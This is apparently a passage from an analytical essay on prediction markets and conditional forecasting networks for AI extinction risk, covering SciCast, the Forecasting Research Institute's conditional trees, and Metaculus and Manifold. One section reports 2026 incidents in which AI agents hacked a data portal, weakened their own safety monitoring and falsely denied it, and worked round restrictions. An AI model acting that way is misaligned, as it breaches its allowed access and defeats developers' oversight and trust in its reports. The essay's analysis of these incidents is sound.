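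The program is still useful because it corrects bad trades, and the chemist's work would be worth little in a market full of bad trades. But it can also erase good information. Twardy says that faber's first version lost thousands of points to a skilful newcomer before he added rules that made it back off. In an AI market, an engineer at a leading company who opened an account to enter one surprising forecast would look like a careless beginner.

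### Paying for activity

By the spring of 2014, SciCast had 473 questions and averaged fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day. Hanson complained in *SciCast Pays Out Big!* that many people connected with the project doubted that payment would help, because they had heard that people respond better to a sense of involvement. The team decided to test payment for four weeks, from May 26 to June 20.

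- On Wednesdays, users could win a badge for their profile.
- On Fridays, they could win a $25 gift card.
- On Tuesdays, they could win both.
- On other days, they could win nothing.

Each prize day, the organisers picked 60 valid forecasts and comments at random to win gift cards. If activity had stayed at its old level, nearly every contribution would have won. The gift cards for all eight prize days cost at most $12,000.

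Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments produced "dramatic activity spikes", while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The design supports this finding fairly well because it tested badges and money both separately and together. The design doesn't establish how much of the extra activity was new, since anyone planning to forecast on Thursday had a good reason to wait until Friday, when they could be paid.

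It also can't show that the forecasts were useful. Careful and careless forecasts earned the same payment, apart from the points at stake. One commenter on Hanson's post told another that the day's edits were "a little too noisy to all count".

These trials probably affected who contributed to SciCast's totals and what they contributed. If the market averaged fewer than 60 contributions a day for its first six months, more than nine-tenths of its 130,000 forecasts came after the team started paying participants. Not all of these forecasts were paid, and some of the increase may have come from new questions or from programs like faber's. Even so, SciCast is not evidence that 10,000 scientists will keep a large network up to date without pay.

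### Paying for accuracy

The team next paid participants for accuracy, which it at first measured a few weeks after each trade. It then ran a larger contest from November 7, 2014 to March 6, 2015, which Hanson announced in *SciCast Pays Huge*. The 15 most accurate participants would each win $2,250 in gift cards, and the next 135 would each get $225. Hanson put the total at $86,000, but the prizes he listed add up to $64,125.

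About half the questions were eligible at any one time, so that the team could compare them with the other half. This was a sensible design because both groups would be open in the same months, to the same people, on the same software.

The gap between the groups could still overstate what the prizes added, because traders who wanted a prize would spend less time on the ineligible questions and might forecast them less accurately. Links between questions could instead make the gap understate the prizes' effect, because a better forecast on an eligible question would also improve the forecast on any ineligible question correctly linked to it.

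The prizes also changed traders' incentives. Sixteenth place paid a tenth as much as fifteenth, so even under a proper scoring rule, someone just outside the top 15 could gain from a reckless bet that would probably fail.

Questions still open in March created a further problem. The contest ranked people by the points they had already earned plus the points they could expect from open bets. The market values an open bet at current prices, which include the effect of the trader's own edit. With b at 100, someone who moved a forecast from 50% to 90% would have an expected profit of 37 points on paper if nobody moved it back. Other traders had a strong incentive to reverse such a move, but with 240 forecasts a day over hundreds of questions, they could easily miss one. Unless the organisers can prevent this, it could seriously distort a contest on AI questions, most of which would still be open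 when the prizes were due.

### How accurate SciCast was

Twardy gives an average error of 0.5 for a coin toss, 0.3 for SciCast and 0.1 for SciCast with prizes, based on 619 completed questions. He says zero is best but does not name the error measure.

The measure gives a coin toss 0.5, so it is probably either the doubled Brier score, which some studies use, or the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. The ordinary Brier score gives a coin toss 0.25. Twardy uses the ordinary version in a later blog post, *The greatest of these is Search*. Berea and colleagues must have used it too in the Greek case, since the doubled version cannot go below 0.0002 when the lowest forecast is 1%.

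For a well-calibrated forecaster, the choice makes no difference on average. Suppose that someone says p and is right to do so, in the sense that the event happens in a proportion p of such cases. The expected error is then

2 × p × (1 − p)

under both measures. An average error of 0.3 is what a calibrated forecaster would get by being 82% sure of every answer, and 0.1 is what the same person would get by being 95% sure.

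So SciCast's forecasts were clearly more informative than a coin toss, but a coin toss is a very weak baseline. Many technology questions are about whether something new will happen by a deadline, and the answer is often no. If 82% of SciCast's questions had turned out "no", someone who knew only that and gave "yes" an 18% chance every time would also have had an average error of 0.3.

IARPA provides a better comparison, which scored SciCast against methods from universities, industry and the intelligence agencies. IARPA reports that independent testing found SciCast more accurate than existing benchmarks "by up to 40%". This is good evidence that SciCast worked, because the testers were not the people who built it. The typical improvement is unclear, since "up to" gives only the best result.

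The same arithmetic makes the effect of the prizes hard to judge. A fall in the score from 0.3 to 0.1 would be enormous if it came from better forecasting, but it could also come from easier questions. If 95% of the questions had the same answer, someone who knew only that would also score 0.1.

Timing could produce an equally large change. The market's Brier score on the Greek question was 0.106 over the question's whole life and 0.0025 over its last two months. The team had not changed the prizes, but by then the deadline was near and Greece was still a member. If the forecasts used to calculate the 0.1 score were made closer to their deadlines than those used for the 0.3, timing would account for part of the gain.

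Comparing eligible and ineligible questions over the same days would remove much of the doubt, particularly if the team chose the eligible ones at random. We can't tell from Twardy's figures whether the 0.3 and the 0.1 come from that comparison or from different periods. The prizes may well have helped, but the threefold improvement is not a reliable estimate of their effect.

DAGGRE's scores are even harder to determine. In *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, a forum user asked for each team's Brier score for each year and said the published accounts were vague and the details "oddly elusive".

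### Whether the links made it more accurate

For an AI risk network, whether the links improved the markets matters at least as much as the accuracy discussed above. The live trials provide very little evidence about this.

DAGGRE outperformed simple averaging before it had links between questions. The Greek case did use a network, but it was a single question whose outcome favoured low probability estimates. SciCast had links from the start, so its average error combines the effects of the links, the traders, the prizes and the choice of questions. The same traders might have done as well with 1,200 separate markets.

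A comparison of DAGGRE's first twelve months with its last eight would have been rough, because the questions changed with events and the traders had gained a year's experience. It would be better to replay SciCast's trades with the links switched off, as Dudík and colleagues did for WiseQ. A new market could go further and switch off a random half of its links while running. The George Mason team compared combinatorial and flat markets in a controlled experiment and in simulations, but neither can show whether the links SciCast's users relied on were correct.

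It is unclear how much people used the links. Hanson wrote in May 2014 that users could make conditional forecasts on most of the 473 questions, but the project's published totals don't separate conditional forecasts from ordinary ones. Laskey and colleagues mention two facts that suggest light use. SciCast never had to remove links to keep its calculations manageable, even after users could add them. It also very rarely had to approximate a trader's lowest possible balance, which it would have done whenever someone's bets overlapped on many questions. If hundreds of people had been building long chains of conditional forecasts, SciCast would probably have had to do both. But careful design could also have prevented this, so the evidence for light use is weak.

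If traders mostly edited single questions, the links between questions were largely the work of whoever first drew them. Each new forecast would have updated the linked questions, but traders would have done little to check the conditional probabilities behind those updates.

### The end of the funding

The SciCast team closed the market in June 2015 because its funding ended. IARPA had scheduled the programme to run from June 2013 to June 2015. The team expected to reopen the market in the autumn with a new sponsor, but had not done so by January 2016. By 2018, only a small demonstration site remained.

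SciCast was expensive to run and had no income of its own, since it paid its users in points and gift cards. Below his announcement, Hanson wrote that a research project with new technology costs much more than a later version would need to. Nothing suggests that the software failed or that the forecasts had disappointed IARPA.

SciCast closed before the deadlines of some of its longer questions. One example asked whether Amazon would deliver its first package by drone by the end of 2017, two and a half years after the market shut. Anyone who bet on that deadline had staked points that would no longer exist when it arrived. Carlsmith's premises run to 2070, so a market on them would need a sponsor willing to fund it for more than twenty times as long as IARPA's two-year programme, or a way to reward forecasters long before the answers were known.

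## AI risk networks built by experts

SciCast's designers hoped that participants would write most of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute began with interviews instead. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the institute's project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It produced conditional trees, small Bayesian networks that lead from earlier events to an ultimate question, in this case whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

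### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters, who are generalists who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers added the superforecasters to include some people who thought the risk was low.

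Each interview lasted about an hour and went roughly as follows:

1. The interviewee gave a probability for extinction by 2100.
2. The interviewer asked for events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that had at least a 10% chance and that would greatly raise this probability.
3. The interviewee chose the best event, or combined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened.
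4. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070.

Interviewers did not ask how likely each event was, and later regretted it. Building a network also requires these probabilities, so the researchers had to collect them in surveys. They noticed that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones.

Staff then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, and some ideas changed along the way. One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life, for example by blacklisting them, and the response is inadequate. The finished question, on "administrative disempowerment", is whether AI systems will do any of five things by 2030. These include keeping 1% of a country's people from their money for a year and stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part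 in a national election. The question leaves out the inadequate response, which may have been what worried the expert most.

### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change his or her forecast on the ultimate question. McCaslin and colleagues measure the change by relative entropy, the quantity that also determines a trader's expected reward under the LMSR. For an earlier event C and the ultimate question U,

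VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

In an LMSR market on U, a trader who agreed with the current price and then learned the answer to C before anyone else would expect to earn b times the VOI.

Someone who is nearly sure that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so the VOI of every question is tiny for that person. To compare people, the researchers divide the VOI by its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning the answer to U itself. This maximum is the entropy of U:

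percentage of maximum = VOI / (−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)), where p = P(U)

For example, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, but would raise the probability of extinction to 10% if disempowerment happened.

- If it does not happen, the probability of extinction has to fall to about 0.05%, so that the two cases average 0.1%.
- The relative entropy is 0.367 if it happens and 0.00015 if it does not.
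- The VOI is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
- The maximum is 0.00791, so the question scores 25%.

This is a very high score, and more than 90% of it comes from an event that the forecaster thinks has a 1-in-200 chance. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a collection of data and code from a related study, includes a question with no value. A forecaster put extinction at 3% and gave a 15% chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, but would keep the extinction estimate at 3% if the attacks happened.

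### Which questions scored well

Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these answers to help choose which to keep. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, all worried about AI, rated random selections of those questions. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

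The table shows the average value of information (VOI) as a percentage of its maximum, and the average factor by which a "yes" answer would multiply a forecaster's probability of extinction. The last question came from a platform.

| Question | VOI, superforecasters | VOI, experts | Factor, superforecasters | Factor, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | not asked | 23 | not asked |
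| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% | 13 | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| High AI spending, with alignment hard and politicians inattentive (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
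| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| A machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

(An aligned AI is one that reliably does what its developers intend. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work.)

According to the superforecasters, the interview questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For later questions, the ratio was eleven, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

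The comparison favours the interview method in two ways. People on forecasting platforms choose questions because they are interesting or important in themselves, not because they bear on extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also selected most of the 13 interview questions because they had done well in the first round. They picked two at random from the bottom half as a check, and the superforecasters gave these 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the platform questions. The result shows that interviews followed by careful selection can find better questions, but not that a typical interview idea is nine times better.

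Even the best questions resolve little of the uncertainty about extinction. A VOI of 6.34% means the forecaster expects almost 94% of it to remain after learning the answer.

### How stable the ratings were

With eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. The forecaster in the worked example supplied most of the 3.55% average for administrative disempowerment; the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The top score of 6.34% also depended on one extreme answer. The researchers kept such answers because an outlier among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group. This is reasonable, but the outlier on the disempowerment question had given it only 1.8% in the one-minute round, when the wording was the same.

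Other ratings changed as much between rounds. For the 2030 questions, the quick and careful ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Every superforecaster gave the revenue question a value of information (VOI) of zero in the quick round, yet it had the second-highest average among the 2030 questions in the careful one. Ratings for the later questions looked much more stable, with an overall correlation of 0.99, but a few extreme scores that stayed high may explain most of this. For the lower-scoring later questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

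The quick answers were only a filter, so they do not directly affect the nine-to-one result. They do show how uncertain people are about such conditional forecasts. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between the average scores of any two questions in either camp, so the order of the table is only a rough guide.

The superforecasters also struggled to keep their numbers consistent. The probability that C and U both happen can't exceed the probability of U, so P(U|C) can be at most P(U) / P(C). Someone who gives extinction 0.25% and disempowerment 16% can't give extinction more than a 1.6% chance if disempowerment happens. Forecasters often broke this rule at first, and the survey software asked them to revise. A combinatorial system would prevent these errors automatically, but consistent numbers can still be inaccurate. Most research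 on forecasting accuracy covers forecasts up to two years ahead, and nobody can yet check how well people forecast events in 2050 or 2070, or how well they forecast what they will think afterwards.

The method was also labour-intensive, requiring more than twenty interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of surveys. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions, so only four to six rated each one. The researchers had asked colleagues who knew the experts well to predict their ratings. For the 2030 questions, these predictions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' actual ratings. An organiser who wants a worried expert's estimates in a network should therefore ask that expert directly.

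### Sixteen scenarios for four events

A network has to show how the answers to different questions combine, which VOI ratings for single questions do not. The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events: administrative disempowerment, feasible extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Seven people gave each combination a probability and then estimated the chance of extinction if it happened.

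On average, they thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as their current estimate if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. In the earlier survey, the million deaths alone had a higher factor, 23. The surveys took place months apart and averaged the answers differently, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but multiplying the four separate factors would have given more than a thousand, which is clearly wrong.

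The survey asked each person for a complete joint distribution over five questions, which took 32 numbers. The same method would need 8,192 scenarios to cover all 13 interview questions. A larger network has to leave out some links, and the survey did not ask forecasters which links they considered safe to omit.

The researchers averaged the scenario probabilities and the conditional probabilities of extinction separately, then multiplied the averages, which can change the total. The combined tree gave a 0.94% probability of extinction, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Part of the rise came from one person, whose estimate had gone from 1% to 4.2% since the first survey. That estimate alone would add 0.6 percentage points to an average of seven people.

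### What would change each camp's mind

The experts in the main survey put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, about 67 times the superforecasters' 0.25%. The superforecasters expected to learn most from questions about visible harm, while the experts expected to learn most from whether anyone had solved alignment. The experts also expected to learn far more from later questions (5.9% on average) than from those resolving by 2030 (0.63%), a statistically significant difference. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were about the same.

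In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied a similar division more closely. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their ultimate question was whether there would be an existential catastrophe by 2100, counting both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

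The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response to AI that spring as the reason. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

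The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the camps closer. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. Concerned participants would worry less if years passed without it. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

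Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative the best questions were for individuals. A concerned participant starts at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, and each has a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". The concerned participant would fall to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The sceptic would rise to 3.37% after a "yes" and fall to 0.41% after a "no". By the formula above, these questions score about 5% and 9.5% of the maximum, which is good by the standards of either study. Yet the concerned participant's lowest figure is well above the sceptic's highest.

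Several questions together might have a larger effect than any one alone, but adding up their separate effects would count some evidence twice. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says it does not know how the questions are correlated. For example, if METR finds signs of power-seeking, AI is probably more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems unaided. The conditional trees study measured such combinations for only four events and one camp. The two studies are also not independent evidence, because all eight superforecasters in the trees study had taken part in the earlier debate.

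Most of the disagreement was about later events, which a network that stops in 2030 would leave out. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

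One highly informative question for each camp was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. But it would be a poor question to build a network around, because it leaves out what the evidence was. If everyone waited for others to change their minds first, it could also make a small change of opinion look large.

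### One network for two camps

A shared network can include a link that only one camp believes in, because the other camp can enter the same probability whether or not the earlier event happens. The camps can also agree that a link exists but disagree about its effect. If experts judged extinction-level pathogens to be feasible, the superforecasters would on average nearly double their estimate of extinction from AI, while the worried experts would lower theirs slightly.

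Some disagreements of this kind may come from the wording of a question. Learning that no aligned AGI exists by 2070 would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. But the statement is true both if nobody has built an AGI and if people have built only unaligned ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have had the first case in mind. A network could use separate questions for whether AGI exists and whether any of it is aligned. The two groups might then agree on what each answer would mean and disagree only about how likely it is.

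Other disagreements will remain even with better wording. One solution is to add a question about which camp has the better model, with arrows to all the events on which the camps differ. Each camp fills in its own tables, and the network weights them by the probability that each camp is right. The following example treats each camp's average answers about the shutdown of a power-seeking AI as one person's beliefs and starts by giving the camps equal weight.

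| | Experts | Superforecasters | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, before the answer | 16.8% | 0.25% | 8.5% |
| Chance of such a shutdown by 2050 | 54% | 38% | 46% |
| Extinction if it happens | 23.5% | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| Extinction if it does not | 8.9% | 0.04% | 3.8% |

If the shutdown happens, the weight on the experts rises from 50% to 59%, because they thought it more likely than the other camp did. Without this change in weight, the shared estimate would rise only to 12.1%. In the shared network, the shutdown is therefore evidence about whose model to trust as well as about AI, while in either camp's own network it would be evidence only about AI.

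The starting weights affect the shared estimate more than any of the answers do. Giving the experts 10% of the weight instead of 50% would lower the first shared estimate from 8.5% to 1.9%. No event before 2100 short of extinction would settle which camp was right, and doing well on short-term questions may be weak evidence of good judgment on long-term ones. Neither camp believes the 8.5% estimate. An organiser could publish the shared figure, but should publish the separate ones with it, because they show readers what the camps disagree about.

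The method also assumes that both camps have the same event in mind, which may not be true. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine an alarming way for the question to resolve "yes", such as an AI resisting a powerful government. A sceptic may imagine something harmless that only technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then be about different events, even though they appear to answer the same question.

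### Testing the criteria on the incidents of 2026

The researchers call the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI the "power-seeking behavior warning shot". The answer is "yes" if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it autonomously does at least one of seven things. These include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring a lot of computing power and evading its developers' attempts to restrain it.

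AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 that might qualify:

- An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age (November 2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.
- OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.
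- Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working round a restriction instead of stopping, as Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The Medicare breach looks like hacking, and the other two look like getting round restraints. But a judge would have to decide whether an agent acts "autonomously" when it goes too far in carrying out a task a person gave it. OpenAI suggested that its agents' behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. The criteria include no rule on whether the motive matters.

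The cost threshold is also ambiguous because "an AI system" in the criteria could mean either a model or an agent, which is a model working with certain instructions and tools. Training a leading model costs far more than $5 million, while starting one more agent costs very little.

The hardest condition to apply is that developers must try to "disable or destroy" the system. It is unclear whether stopping one agent mid-task counts or whether the developer must withdraw the model altogether. Retraining a model to stop it misbehaving arguably destroys the old version. Anthropic suspended internet access, which limited what its models could do in tests but left them running. A strict judge could decide that none of the three incidents qualifies, while a lenient one could accept the Medicare breach once OpenAI switched off the agent responsible.

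The decision would have a large effect on a network. Using the averages above, a "yes" raises the shared estimate from 8.5% to 14.1%, and a "no" by 2050 lowers it to 3.8%. The superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance over 27 years, so they probably had something rarer in mind than a company ending an agent's session. If a judge counted a minor incident as a "yes", the network's estimate would rise as much as if the more serious event had happened.

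The trees study's question about deception, due by 2030, is easier to satisfy. It resolves "yes" if one of the top three AI companies, or an official inquiry, investigates an unintended action and reports that the AI acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or users. OpenAI's report of an agent that falsely denied weakening its monitoring comes close to meeting this condition and may already meet it. The superforecasters had put the chance of a "yes" at 32% and the experts at 66%.

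Administrative disempowerment has the opposite problem, because ordinary software might meet its criteria without any sign of dangerous AI. According to the question's notes, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over suspected financial crime. That is equivalent to a little over 1% of the UK's population, although some people have several accounts and the question requires a freeze of at least a year. If banks left such decisions to AI, a strict anti-fraud policy could trigger the warning.

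Question writers have tried several ways around these problems. Many of the 75 questions leave the decision to a panel of experts. One asks whether Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that an AI meeting his definition of an APS system exists. These methods stay closer to the original idea, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. Other questions use counts, such as how often members of the US Congress mention AI safety compared with how often they mentioned Covid in 2021. Counts are easy to check but may not measure what matters, since Congress could discuss AI safety often without acting on it.

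The shutdown question would be better if it separated the AI's behaviour from the developer's response. Three questions could cover whether an AI hacked an outside system without being told to, how much damage it caused, and whether the developer withdrew the model. Forecasters could then distinguish a serious breach from a minor one, and a prompt withdrawal from none.

How society responds to an AI incident can determine whether the incident raises or lowers a forecast of catastrophe. When a reader asked why experts thought disempowerment would make extinction more likely instead of alarming people into action, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the type of incident might matter. In the *Roots of Disagreement* study, concerned participants would have lowered their estimates after a series of escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they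 expected society to react. A network that recorded these different incidents only as "a warning shot" could not represent both judgments.

### Models of the mechanism

The events in a conditional tree are indicators and need not cause the catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask interviewees to limit themselves to causes. For example, revenue from deep learning can be a useful sign of fast progress without being a step toward extinction. Other projects have tried to model the steps themselves.

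The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which Clarke, Cottier and colleagues described in a 2022 report, built its model from published arguments and conversations with experts. The model covers the possible routes to human-level AI, how quickly AI might improve after that, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, how much safety research would help, and how people might lose control. The project's software can hold probabilities and calculate their consequences, but the project mainly produced the model's structure rather than a set of expert forecasts. The conditional trees study, by contrast, collected numbers for a few events and left out most of the reasoning between them. A combinatorial system could start from the project's diagram, but many of its questions concern abstract properties of future AI and would need criteria that someone could apply to answer them.

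The 2025 report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers a narrower subject, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and quantifies the risk. Its nine models, each for a different kind of attack, estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each stage and the damage they do. Human experts supplied some of the estimates in a Delphi study, in which people revise their answers after seeing the group's, and language models playing the part of experts supplied others. Both linked their estimates to AI systems' scores on tests of hacking ability, so a new test result can change the forecast without a new round of interviews.

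The cyberattack models also use Monte Carlo simulation to track the uncertainty in the estimates. Each run draws its inputs from the ranges the experts consider plausible, so together the runs give a range of possible risks instead of a single figure. The conditional trees study used resampling to test how much its rankings depended on particular raters, but its trees show only averages.

How the program draws the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four steps, and that half the experts give every step an 80% chance while the other half give every step 40%. If the program draws each step separately, from any expert, each step averages 60% and the average risk is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If it draws all of one expert's answers together, half the runs give 41% and half give 2.6%, for an average of 22%. Drawing the steps separately makes the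 catastrophe look less likely and the experts seem to agree more than they do. In the two studies of AI risk, the best short-term questions explained only a small part of the disagreement between camps, so an organiser should keep each person's answers together.

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used a related method called probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how failures of individual parts could combine into an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. Assessors work through possible routes to harm, place the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgment. Bands suit estimates as unstable as those in the conditional trees study, where one person's rating of the same question could move from 1.8% to 25%. But a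 combinatorial system needs a single probability for every question, so someone would have to choose a number within each band before anyone could bet against it.

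## Conditional AI questions and combination bets on public platforms

Anyone can now forecast the main questions from the conditional trees study. In August 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a series based on the work of McCaslin and colleagues. The series includes the ultimate question, four of the most informative earlier questions, and a conditional pair that links each of the four to the ultimate question. The same questions are on Manifold, where people bet play money. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest real-money platforms, people bet billions of dollars on combinations of events, mostly in sport.

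### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

People on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site scores them once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how users can join two yes-or-no questions, called the parent and the child. Forecasters give the child two probabilities, one in case the parent turns out "yes" and one in case it turns out "no". Metaculus scores only the one that applies, so the other works like a called-off bet. (It later allowed numerical child questions, but the parent must still be yes or no.)

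In the site's first example, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. Comparing people's answers to both questions can reveal disagreement about how the two outcomes are linked, even among people who agree on Alphabet's and Bing's prospects.

A conditional pair is the same as the table for a question with one parent in a Bayesian network, but Metaculus doesn't calculate anything from it. If Bing had a 20% chance of reaching 5%, Alphabet's overall chance of falling below $1 trillion should be 46%, and it should be between 44% and 56% whatever Bing's chances. If forecasters on the separate Alphabet question said 30%, the site would not correct them, and nobody could profit from correcting them.

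The ultimate question in the AI series is lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024). In January 2025 it had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. Given those figures, the upper half of the forecasts must have averaged about 37%, so the two camps from the study seem to be on Metaculus too. By October 2025 the question had 76 forecasters and stood at 2%. One of the four indicators asks whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. It stood at 80%, with 34 forecasters.

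Questions that are conditional only in their wording have attracted more people. Will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) had 142 forecasters and also stood at 2%. An older set, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), works more like Carlsmith's chain:

- The human population falls by at least 10% within five years, at some point before 2100: 35%, from 413 forecasters.
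- If there is such a catastrophe, AI is the cause: 27%, from 433 forecasters.
- If there is an AI catastrophe, it kills at least 95% of people: 45%, from 241 forecasters, with a range of 13% to 86%.

Multiplying the three gives about 4%.

Because these questions aren't linked, their answers can be inconsistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Metaculus forecasts seemed to contradict each other. Forecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than 95% of people. These are different events, and both figures could be right if only about one in forty such catastrophes led to extinction by 2100. But on another Metaculus question, 44 people put the chance of extinction within 20 years of a catastrophe of roughly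 that size at 22%.

The newer figures are also hard to reconcile. The general extinction question, posted by jzima (2017), stood at 1% for all causes combined, half the forecast for AI alone reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Ignoring rounding, the two forecasts are consistent only if such a small group would have at least an even chance of surviving until 2100.

### Two traders on Manifold

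Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause...* puts the study's conditional questions into a single market. These are its prices for three of the four indicators:

| Event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

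The fourth indicator is conditional on an AI catastrophe before 2050. It gives a 66% probability of extinction if the response is insufficient and 4% otherwise. Extinction again means fewer than 5,000 people alive.

These prices are much higher than the study's. Even the worried experts gave extinction only 23.5% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI.

The prices are also almost impossible to reconcile. The overall chance of extinction has to lie between the two figures in every row, so it is at most 13% according to the revenue row and at least 13% according to the shutdown row. Apart from rounding, it must be exactly 13%, which requires revenue growth to be certain and a shutdown to be impossible. Someone who gave the shutdown a 46% chance, midway between the study's two camps, would get an overall chance of 28% from the shutdown row.

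A market with one joint distribution could not show these prices, because an edit to one row would have changed the others. On Manifold, a trader would have to notice the conflict and correct it by hand. Only two traders had bet on this market, and they had staked 230 mana (the site's play money) between them, less than a quarter of the 1,000 mana a new user gets for joining. The prices therefore reflect the opinions of one or two people, and quoting them as the view of a crowd would be a mistake.

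Another conditional market, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe...*, is about what level of AI risk people should have assumed in 2023. It had 17 traders and 388 mana in bets.

### Combination bets priced on request

Kalshi and Polymarket normally work as exchanges that match buyers with sellers. Both also offer "combos", which bookmakers call parlays. A combo joins several bets, or "legs", and pays only if all of them win. Few combos would ever find a buyer and a seller at the same moment, so both platforms ask professional traders for a price each time a user wants one. Polymarket's *Combos* describes the procedure:

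1. A user chooses the legs and requests a price.
2. Market makers have 400 milliseconds to make an offer.
3. The user sees the best offer and has ten seconds to accept it.
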